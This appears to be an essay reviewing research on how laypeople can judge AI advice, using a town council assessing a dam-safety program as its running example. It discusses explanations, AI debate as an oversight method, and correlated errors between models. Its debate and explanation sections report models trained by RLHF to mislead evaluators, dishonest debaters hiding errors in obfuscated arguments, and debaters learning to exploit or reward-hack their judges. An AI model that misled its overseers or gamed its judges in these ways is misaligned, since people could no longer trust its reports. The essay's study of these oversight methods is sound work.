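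Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reach a similar view in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on false AI output. They report that citations and visible inconsistencies made people rely less on wrong answers, while explanations alone could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. General warnings did little. Medical students who saw the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes were no less inclined to take its diagnostic advice than students who didn't. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail seemed more useful, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. The dam program's supplier could probably help the council more by listing the dams the program had misjudged than by putting a disclaimer on every page.

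### Length, tone and the feeling of understanding

People may also respond to an explanation without taking in much of it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict from students' records whether they would finish university or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 73% of the time, and then chose again. Some saw no explanation, while the others saw which facts had most influenced the suggestion, shown as highlighting in the student's record, a bar chart or a longer text.

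When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their minds 43% of the time. The text explanation had the largest effect. For people with no experience of AI, the odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. These readers switched in 77% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right, so their switching was almost no evidence that the AI was right. Readers with experience of AI switched less often and were slightly more discerning, switching in 51% of cases when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong.

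This is some evidence that longer explanations are more persuasive, since the text took people about four times as long as a bare suggestion and contained the same information as the chart and the highlighting. But Spillner and colleagues collected the data for the text and the bar chart in a second round, with a different AI, so some of the difference may come from the suggestions themselves. The analysis was also exploratory, because they had set out to study something else and changed course when they found how little attention people paid to the explanations. They had hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction.

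A confident tone seems to make readers less critical. Park and colleagues reworded the same reasoning with phrases such as "without doubt" or with hedges such as "perhaps". Half of the people who read the hedged version reported an error, compared with 47% for the neutral version and 41% for the confident one. These averages appear to include people who read sound reasoning, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. However, the effect was strongest for omissions, which people already tended to miss. Tone did not affect how much readers agreed with the AI or said they trusted it. Asking the councillors whether a confident report had swayed them would therefore reveal little.

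It isn't a good sign either if an explanation feels helpful. When people in Palod and colleagues' experiment said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They were most likely to call the one-sided explanations helpful, which were written afterwards by another model that had no part in producing the answer.

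Training models to please their readers may make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made models better at convincing evaluators but not more often correct. Palod and colleagues suspect that such training made the one-sided explanations so persuasive, but they didn't compare models with and without it, and neither did Irons or Spillner and their colleagues. The later experiments partly support Wen's finding, since explanations often raised acceptance much more than accuracy. The damage was smaller when readers could see the evidence.

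Lack and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion in an essay based on other people's research. They think that displayed reasoning makes a program look like something that thinks, but that people defer to it only if they also believe it knows more than they do. On this account, showing the reasoning could increase deference in a councillor who assumes the program is an expert but have no effect on one who doesn't. They cite experiments on skin diagnoses in which AI explanations led laypeople to follow wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

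Lack and colleagues go further than the experiments support when they discourage developers from asking models to give users any reasons. Lim and colleagues' readers found errors because they could see the steps, and people who had no idea how to solve Palod and colleagues' problems did best when they saw the full trace. A council that received only the word "unsafe" would lose whatever chance it had of noticing a mistake.

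### What the council should ask for

The measured rates can replace the guesses in the dam example. The last column starts from the 33% that the flag alone justifies.

| What readers had | Likelihood ratio if convinced | Danger if convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Text explanation, readers new to AI (Spillner and colleagues) | 1.05 | 34% |
| Answer alone (Palod and colleagues) | 1.14 | 36% |
| One-sided explanation (Palod and colleagues) | 1.3 | 39% |
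| Reasoning trace (Palod and colleagues) | 1.4 | 41% |
| Two-sided explanation (Palod and colleagues) | 1.4 | 42% |
| AI explanation without the source (Irons and colleagues) | 1.6 | 45% |
| Documents one click away (Warren and colleagues) | 2.1 | 51% |
| Full article (Irons and colleagues) | 3.5 | 64% |
| Three relevant passages (Irons and colleagues) | 4.4 | 69% |

The tasks differed in difficulty, so only rows from the same experiment are directly comparable. Checking where a study took place is much easier than judging a physics answer, which explains part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Showing laypeople the evidence is the best-supported way to help them, because Irons and colleagues compared it directly with an AI explanation and found a large difference. There is weaker support for showing them opposing reasons. One-sided explanations mainly make people more likely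 to accept the machine's answer. Length and a confident tone appear to do the same, but the evidence for this is thinner.

The council could therefore send the forty pages back and ask for a version in plain steps, with the survey reading next to each claim and the best reasons for thinking the dam is safe. This would cost the firm very little. The councillors could then check the readings themselves, which might move them closer to the lower rows of the table. They still couldn't judge the program's soil model, and on that point the reasons for thinking the dam is safe would be most useful as questions for an engineer.

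## Does hearing two machines argue help a non-expert judge?

A second program, trained to win an argument against the first, could also give the reasons for thinking the dam is safe. If it could win only by exposing a real mistake, it would have to be more specific than the single model that gave Palod and colleagues' participants reasons on both sides.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge as a way to train them on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Researchers usually compare this method, called debate, with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for one answer, right or wrong.

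### How a judge could settle a question she can't answer

Two equally able systems each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

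Each side attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a question the judge can settle, such as how long it takes to get a passport. The judge decides between Alaska and Bali without hearing everything that matters about them.

This could work for very long arguments too. Suppose a system miscounts the prime numbers below a million. Its opponent asks it to count the lower and upper halves separately. At least one of these counts must also be wrong, so the opponent picks a wrong one and asks the system to split that half again. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. Ten rounds of halving would reduce a thousand-step argument about the dam to one step, as long as the opponent always knew which half contained the mistake.

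The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, each side does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle a far wider class of problems than she could by checking one adviser's proof. But perfect debaters never miss a mistake, and Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to test whether real debaters come close.

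"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels. The honest one won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the dishonest one could change its answer. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, which made the judge's task much easier than the council's.

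Irving and colleagues also worried about whether people could settle even the last step of a debate. In a debate about an advanced proof, that step might be a short inference full of words the judge has never seen, though she might still follow its logic. A debate about the dam could end with a dispute over how fast water moves through a certain clay, which a councillor couldn't settle by logic and would need a test result or an engineer to resolve.

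### An error that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tried the game with human debaters and physics puzzles. They found that the dishonest side could win by building a long argument with a fatal error that neither side knew how to find. They call this an obfuscated argument.

They illustrate it with a huge number that a quick test shows isn't prime, although nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some point and none above it. The honest debater knows that one claim is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor. If the debate splits the claims further, the honest debater still can't tell which part is false, and almost every step the judge checks will be correct.

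The dishonest side can do this without knowing where its error is. It picks a claim that would support its answer and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. It argues for that claim, then repeats the process many times. Unless it happens to be defending the truth, it ends up with plausible false claims that together support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

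A judge who refuses to believe long arguments will often reject the honest side too, because an expert may recognise the answer from experience and still need dozens of steps to justify it to a layperson. Checking steps at random helps very little. If a bad argument has one error in a thousand steps, a judge who checks twenty will find nothing wrong 98% of the time, so a clean result is only 1.02 times as likely with a sound argument as with a bad one.

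*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this problem. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They break that claim down in the same way until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error, and gains more if the error was large.

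Suppose a bad argument depends on ten claims all being true, but one is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover again hides the error among ten smaller claims, the gap shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an error it can't locate, while the estimator's doubts are enough to defeat the argument.

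The estimator can raise the same doubts about a good argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't greatly change the conclusion. They measure this with a number, ρ:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one part is wrong

If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most studies show this has a ρ of 4. A 1% chance of error in each study then creates at most a 4% risk that the conclusion is wrong. An argument that fails if any of its twenty steps fails has a ρ of 20, so a 1% chance of error in each step could create a 20% risk.

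The rules reject a true conclusion if the only arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense when the aim is to avoid rewarding an AI system for a false claim. But if the true conclusion were that the dam is unsafe, rejecting it would be the dangerous mistake for a council.

The guarantee also had to be corrected, because an earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly. Three of the six authors found and fixed the resulting error in the main theorem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to follow the new rules and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

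### When the debaters know something the judge doesn't

In 2020 Ought, a research organisation, tested whether people could judge an argument about a text they hadn't read. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert chose quotations that counted against the claim. Each judge then rated a single step of the argument, and the claim passed only if all its steps passed.

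Judges who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With the full arguments, accuracy on 49 claims reached 69%, but Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the results, and other settings gave 59% and 55%. Judges often failed to notice missing evidence. The opposing expert couldn't help, because quoting a review can't show what it leaves out. In a debate about the dam, the side arguing against the report should be free to point out that the report never mentions the old pipe.

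Later experiments used questions about long stories. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people choose the right answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions from the same collection and found that debate did help. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, note that the 2022 judges had limited time to read the story, while the 2023 judges couldn't read it but could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. Because these conditions all changed at once, it is unclear which change mattered most.

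Hiding the story probably mattered a good deal. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid it from the judges. After debates between language models, human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time, and AI judges did so 76% of the time. The debaters had read the story, so each could bring up passages the other had left out.

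Giving the debaters private information is a convenient way to imitate an expert, but it makes the judge's task easier than it would be with a real one. A judge who isn't shown a story can still understand a sentence quoted from it, whereas a councillor may not understand a line from the dam survey. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested AI judges on code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

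### Judges who start with a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) put people in a position more like the council's. Their five experiments involved 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people had or had not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with the false belief.

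Participants then answered a narrower question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or paid for research into them and gave up. They gave an answer, read a debate and answered again. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the answers in three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters had no hidden document to quote from. Other participants questioned a single adviser, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others.

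| | Number judging | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Majority vote after debate | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Confidence-weighted vote after debate | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

After a debate, 19 of the 92 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 switched the other way. With a single adviser, 16 of 80 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy did not improve, but the group's average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

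But 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, and in a group of 92 it could be luck. The group also happened to start below 50%, which left more room to improve. In two of the other experiments, another 232 people answered after reading a debate and before discussing it. With them included, 324 people went from 48% right to 59%, which is very unlikely to be chance. Being convinced by a debate would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 and would raise the council's 33% to about 41%. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations, which came from a single machine, did about as well, though on different questions.

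Among the 92, people who began with the false general belief improved most, from 20% right to 44%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing at random. People who began with the true belief improved from 62% to 70%.

Voting gave the best results. Carro and colleagues formed each group afterwards from three people who had read the same debate, so the members never met. A majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, about what one would expect from three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time. Giving more weight to confident members raised this to 65.3%, a gain of only two groups out of 72. Voting helped much less when members shared a mistake. Groups in which most members had begun with the false belief were right only 44% of the time, even with weighted votes.

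When people discussed a debate in groups, their confidence rose but their accuracy hardly changed. The councillors might therefore do better to vote before they talk. They could also note how sure each of them is. People who rated their confidence at 85 or higher after a debate were right 75% of the time, although fewer than three in ten answers met that threshold.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the evidence is poor. The 58.4% in the table was not significantly better than chance. People also answered different questions before and after the debate, so the rise from 50.6% may only mean that the later questions were easier.

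In most of the tests, debate helped AI judges little or made them less accurate. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. When the researchers instructed Claude to start from the false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate. It would not be safe for the council to have a weaker model judge the debate in its place.

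### Claims that people already argue about

Debate had produced better results a year earlier with more familiar questions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The judges could question the debaters, who had scientific sources to cite.

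Over 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 sessions with a single adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 percentage points higher with debates than with an adviser. Among sceptics, the difference was about 5 points and could have been due to chance. The same 68 people judged all the sessions, so the results are less certain than the number of sessions suggests.

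In Rahman and colleagues' study, people with a single adviser accepted its answer in about 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.3, the same as for Palod and colleagues' one-sided explanations. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, half of the people who had started with the right one gave it up.

If people judged true and false claims equally well after a debate, their 70.1% accuracy would correspond to a likelihood ratio of 2.3, enough to raise the council's 33% to 54%. But they were already right 63% of the time before reading anything, so most of that accuracy comes from what they already knew. Their confidence was also not very informative. The Brier score measures the gap between stated confidence and the truth, so lower is better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after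 hearing an adviser.

The higher accuracy in Rahman and colleagues' experiment could come from the cited sources, the judges' questions or the judges' familiarity with COVID-19 after years of news coverage. The council can provide sources and allow questions, but it can't quickly gain that kind of familiarity with dams.

### Trusting the contest

Someone who judges a debate doesn't have to trust either speaker. The councillors could assume that both programs would make any claim that helped them win. According to the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the hope is that the judge comes to fully understand why an answer is correct and doesn't defer much to the model. This would make debate a way of judging the argument.

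People who are right 59% of the time have not reached that understanding. A councillor who watches the opposing program fail to find a mistake hasn't checked the argument either. She infers that it is sound because a capable opponent would have found any mistake. She is still relying on a source, the contest itself, and she can ask how often such contests end with the right answer.

How much a judge learns from a warning surviving a debate depends on how often the opponent exposes false warnings. Suppose that true warnings always survive, and that the opponent exposes the mistake in 80% of false ones. Survival then has a likelihood ratio of 5, and the probability of danger rises to 71%. If the opponent exposes only half of the false warnings, the ratio is 2 and the probability is 50%. These figures assume that the judge always recognises a real mistake when the opponent points it out, so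 an ordinary councillor would learn less.

Both experiments used two copies of the same model. This keeps the sides equally strong, which Irving and colleagues wanted because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, which neither will correct. If the model uses the wrong method for old earth dams, the debate may never address the method. Using a different company's model as the opponent could help, even if it is slightly weaker. If both models work only from the survey, though, the debate won't reveal a pipe that the survey missed.

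Debate also becomes less trustworthy if the debaters learn what the judge likes to hear. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, described a judge's character to four language models and asked which side of a moral question they would rather argue. The models tended to choose the side that such a judge would favour, even when it conflicted with their own earlier answers. They were more persuasive when they argued for those earlier answers, which somewhat supports the idea that lying is harder. However, the judge in those debates was another AI model, and the questions had no agreed right answer.

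In the 2026 experiments, the debaters didn't know what each person believed, and nobody had trained them on the judges' reactions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested such training on mathematics problems with an AI judge. When a single model was trained to please the judge, its scores kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With debate training, accuracy rose along with the scores. An opponent therefore seems to limit how far a model can exploit its judge, but it may not prevent this entirely. Carro and colleagues mention another experiment in which debate training made answers to mathematics problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

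The councillors have an obvious bias of this kind, because they would rather not raise taxes to pay for repairs. A program trained on their past decisions could learn to mention the cost whenever it argued that a dam was safe. Its opponent could reply that the cost has nothing to do with whether the dam will hold, but the councillors might still want to believe that it will. They could protect themselves a little by asking people from another town to judge the debate, since those people wouldn't pay for the repairs.

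## Can non-experts tell a reliable machine from an unreliable one?

A council that can't settle a technical dispute by listening to both sides may still be able to work out which side to trust. Suppose the town's program gives the verdict "unsafe" and a rival firm's program gives "safe". Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a novice could choose between two human experts who disagree. His novice has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to use, and no time to become an expert before deciding. He compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

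Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have about rival experts:

- the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and licences
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman was partly answering Hardwig, who had described a layperson's trust in an expert as blind. Goldman accepted that the novice usually lacks the expert's reasons, but argued that she may have her own reasons for thinking one expert's reasons are better than another's.

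### How well each side argues

A novice can check some statements in an expert's argument because they lie outside the special field. Goldman calls these exoteric. She can't check the esoteric ones, and the argument usually depends mostly on those. So she can seldom justify believing a conclusion by verifying the premises and seeing that they support it, which Goldman calls direct justification. But she may notice that one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence, while the other offers none. Even if she can't tell whether the rebuttals are any good, she can infer that the expert who offers them probably knows more, and so is more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect justification, which uses the argument as evidence about its source.

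He gave little weight to quick, smooth answers, because practised debaters and coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. These signs are nearly worthless for judging language models, since even a poor model answers any objection within seconds in fluent prose. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 1,042 questions to 15 models and scored their free-text answers for relevance and factual correctness. The two scores tended to move in opposite directions. Only about half of the legal rules that the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong rule or did not exist. A council that chose the program whose answers seemed most relevant could easily choose the worse one.

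Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers a test that depends less on polish. In her example, someone who rejects evolution claims that there are no fossils of one species changing into another. A palaeontologist describes a line of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the other person repeats the claim. Even a layperson who knows nothing about fossils can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist. Anderson calls this failure to answer dialogic irrationality. If the person had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply would have been false, but a layperson couldn't have faulted it on these grounds because it had the form of an answer.

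Language models can nearly always produce a reply with the right form, so few would fail this test. The test works better on the firm that sells the program. If an engineer has published a list of dams the program misjudged, and the firm keeps advertising 90% accuracy without mentioning the list, a councillor can notice this without knowing who is right about the dams.

When two copies of one model debate each other, winning also doesn't show that the winner knows more, because both copies know the same things. The winner may have won because the truth was easier to defend, or by luck. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, a win in such a debate was only weak evidence that the winner was right.

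### The people behind the program

Anderson thinks laypeople should ask three things about anyone who makes a scientific claim: whether they have the expertise to know, whether they are honest, and whether they answer objections from others who know the field. She ranks expertise on a scale from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to researchers whose findings their colleagues build on and the leaders of the field. Anyone with a school education can find out most of this online. She tried these questions on global warming, starting from Wikipedia, and soon reached a 2004 survey of published research in which 75% of the papers endorsed or took for granted that people were changing the climate, 25% took no position, and none disagreed.

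A program has no degrees or prizes. Marchal and colleagues propose that a trustworthy AI source should show competence, falsifiability and good epistemic conduct, which is close to Anderson's list. A council would struggle to judge these for itself, but it can more easily look up who tested the program. It should find out whether the testers were dam engineers, who paid them, and whether the firm chose the test dams or had already used them to build the program. Few programs will have anything like the research literature on climate. Anderson advises suspending judgement when experts haven't yet reached a consensus, which for the council means paying for an inspection.

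Testers sometimes use another AI model to mark a program's answers, which can inflate the program's score. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used some models' answers as the marking key for others. Each marker scored less accurate models too highly, because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The inflation was often worst for models from the marker's own company. A council should therefore ask whether the program was marked against what engineers found in the dams or against another program's answers.

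Interests are among the easiest things for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove bias, since companies may pay mainly for studies of their most promising drugs. But a reader who knows only who paid has good reason to be less impressed by a favourable report that a company funded.

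A firm's financial interest can make some of its program's verdicts less reliable and others more so. If the firm behind the town's program also sells repairs, it may have set the program to flag dams readily. Suppose this raised the share of unsafe dams it flags from 90% to 98%, and the share of safe dams it flags from 20% to 40%. If one dam in ten is unsafe, a flagged dam would then have a 21% chance of being unsafe instead of 33%, and a dam declared safe would have a 0.4% chance instead of 1.4%. The council should therefore be more willing to believe a verdict that goes against the firm's interest.

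Goldman worried more about a bias that affects a whole field. A novice who asked other experts for a second opinion would then hear the same biased view and become more confident in the mistake.

### When several machines agree

Imagine that the council runs its survey data through three programs. Each is right about 90% of safe dams and 90% of unsafe ones, and all three flag the dam. As before, each flag from such a program has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the programs make their mistakes independently, the council can multiply:

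9 × 9 × 9 = 729

Starting from even odds, the odds of danger are now 729 to 1. But if the three programs are copies of one program sold under different names, the second and third flags were certain to follow from the first, so they add no evidence and the odds are 9 to 1.

Goldman proved the general point. When two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio for their agreement is

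P(X believes | true) / P(X believes | false) × P(Y believes | X believes, true) / P(Y believes | X believes, false)

The part after the multiplication sign is what Y adds. If Y blindly follows a guru, X, then Y always agrees, so this part is 1 / 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, because 0.8 / 0.8 is again 1. It counts only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right. This could be because Y ran a separate experiment, or because Y examined X's reasons and would probably have noticed a mistake. A program that reads another program's report can therefore add some evidence, provided it sometimes catches errors.

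Goldman concluded that novices can't simply count experts. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not think a novice had reason to side with the creationists. John Pollock suggested to him that a novice may assume experts are independent until there is evidence against it. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field have so often learned from the same person. Lackey and other philosophers have challenged his argument about numbers, but the formula itself is ordinary probability. The important factor for the council is how independent programs are, which researchers have recently measured for language models.

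Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Part of the reason may be that some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026) allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how plausible each question's wrong options were. Pairs of models still failed together more often than those estimates predicted.

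The closest match to the council's three programs comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They gave 400 pairs of answers to three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and asked which answer in each pair was better. The models were right between 91% and 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models err on exactly the same questions. By a standard formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

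If the errors of the three dam programs were correlated to the same degree, their agreement would be worth much less than 729 to 1:

| Programs that flag the dam | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 14 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | about 19 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

The 14 to 1 odds follow directly from the correlation. The 19 to 1 odds also depend on how errors cluster, and assume a common statistical pattern called the beta-binomial. These odds assume the council starts out thinking the dam is as likely to be safe as unsafe. If it instead starts by assuming that one dam in ten is unsafe, the probability of danger after three flags is 99% with independent errors, about 67% with the correlated errors and 50% with copies.

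The correlation for dam programs could be quite different, because comparing two answers is not much like assessing an embankment. Some of the shared errors may also be faults in the answer key. If the key is wrong about a pair, all three models are marked wrong for choosing the better answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions, but the strength of this tendency varied a good deal with the grading method, which is another reason for caution about exact figures.

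Agreement among models is still some evidence that they are right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Each model was right about 68% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if the models had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions.

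Voting among models is often no more accurate than using the best one. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best member did better than the panel. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), the most popular answer among seven models was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the best single model. A council that knows which program is best should probably rely on that one, but it needs the programs' track records to identify it.

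Buying from different companies does not guarantee independent opinions. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared their errors about as much as three models from Google did. In the fact-checking experiment *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two models with the most similar errors came from different families. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small, freely available ones, and the correlation between their errors was only 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, and a mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models alone. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between models can be a good check on an answer when the models make different mistakes.

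If the council has past cases, it can measure how independent the programs are by running them on the same old dams and counting how often they were wrong together. Without such a count, it should treat three agreeing programs as only a little better than one. Disagreement is easier to use. With the correlation in the table, two of the programs would disagree on 8% of dams. Their verdicts would then cancel out, so the council would know no more about the dam than before, but it would have a clear reason to call an engineer.

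### What a track record can show

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, even though a novice who can't answer a field's questions seems unable to tell whether someone else has answered them correctly. His solution was that novices can sometimes check a statement later that they can't check now (in his terms, it changes from esoteric to exoteric). If an astronomer predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, ordinary people can't assess the prediction now, but anyone in Santa Fe can look up on the day. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something that novices don't. Proven experts can then vouch for others, such as the people they have trained, so a novice doesn't need a separate track record for everyone.

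A good record could also be luck. Goldman points out that a doctor who picks the right medicine out of thousands is unlikely to have guessed it. A dam verdict has only two possible answers, so a correct guess is more likely. A program that chose its verdicts by tossing a coin would have about a 1% chance of being right about at least nine dams out of ten. A firm that tried a hundred such programs could expect to find one with a record that good. The council should therefore ask how many versions the firm tested, and on how many dams.

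It should also ask how many of those dams were unsafe. A program that misses a quarter of unsafe dams would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time. If only one dam in ten is unsafe, a test needs about a hundred dams to include ten unsafe ones.

Even a long record can mislead if the firm reduces it to one accuracy figure, because accuracy depends on the form of the question. The best model in Manrique and colleagues' test answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions about Colombian law correctly. When the models had to answer in their own words, as people mostly ask chatbots to do, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. That score isn't the share of answers that were right, so the drop is hard to measure exactly. The models finished in nearly the same order on both kinds of question, so a buyer could use the multiple-choice test to compare them, but not to judge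 whether any of them was good enough. The researchers gave the models no internet access, and a model that can look up the law may do better.

An accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish between a wrong verdict and no verdict. Suppose two programs each judge 80 out of 100 dams correctly. The first is wrong about the remaining 20, while the second is wrong about 2 and returns "cannot determine" for 18. Both are 80% accurate, but when the second gives a verdict, it is right 98% of the time. The council would much prefer the second program, since an engineer could check the 18 undetermined dams.

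Consistency matters as well. A program with 90% accuracy might be right about the same 90 out of 100 dams every time, or it might have a 90% chance of being right about any dam each time it runs. In the second case, the council could run it five times, take the majority verdict and be right 99% of the time. In the first, running it again would only repeat its mistakes. If the council reruns the program on its own dam and the verdict changes, the verdict is plainly unreliable, but one that stays the same may still be wrong.

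### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

Outsiders can use a track record only if it includes results they can recognise. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field obvious if it has such results and subtle if it doesn't. Anyone can tell whether a mechanic has fixed a car. Most people can't judge an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash, which gives them reason to trust the profession's licences. They can also have reason to trust a subtle field if an obvious one relies on it. Nguyen can't assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and everyone can see that reactors work.

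Some fields have neither a test that outsiders can use nor a link to a field that has one. Nguyen calls these cognitive islands, and suggests that morality and the appreciation of art may be among them. In these fields, people have to choose experts using the same judgement they want the experts to correct. Someone with fairly good moral judgement may find a good adviser, but someone raised among white supremacists, as in Lackey's example, will probably pick a bad one. The bad adviser then makes this person's judgement worse, which affects their next choice of adviser. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and thinks it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

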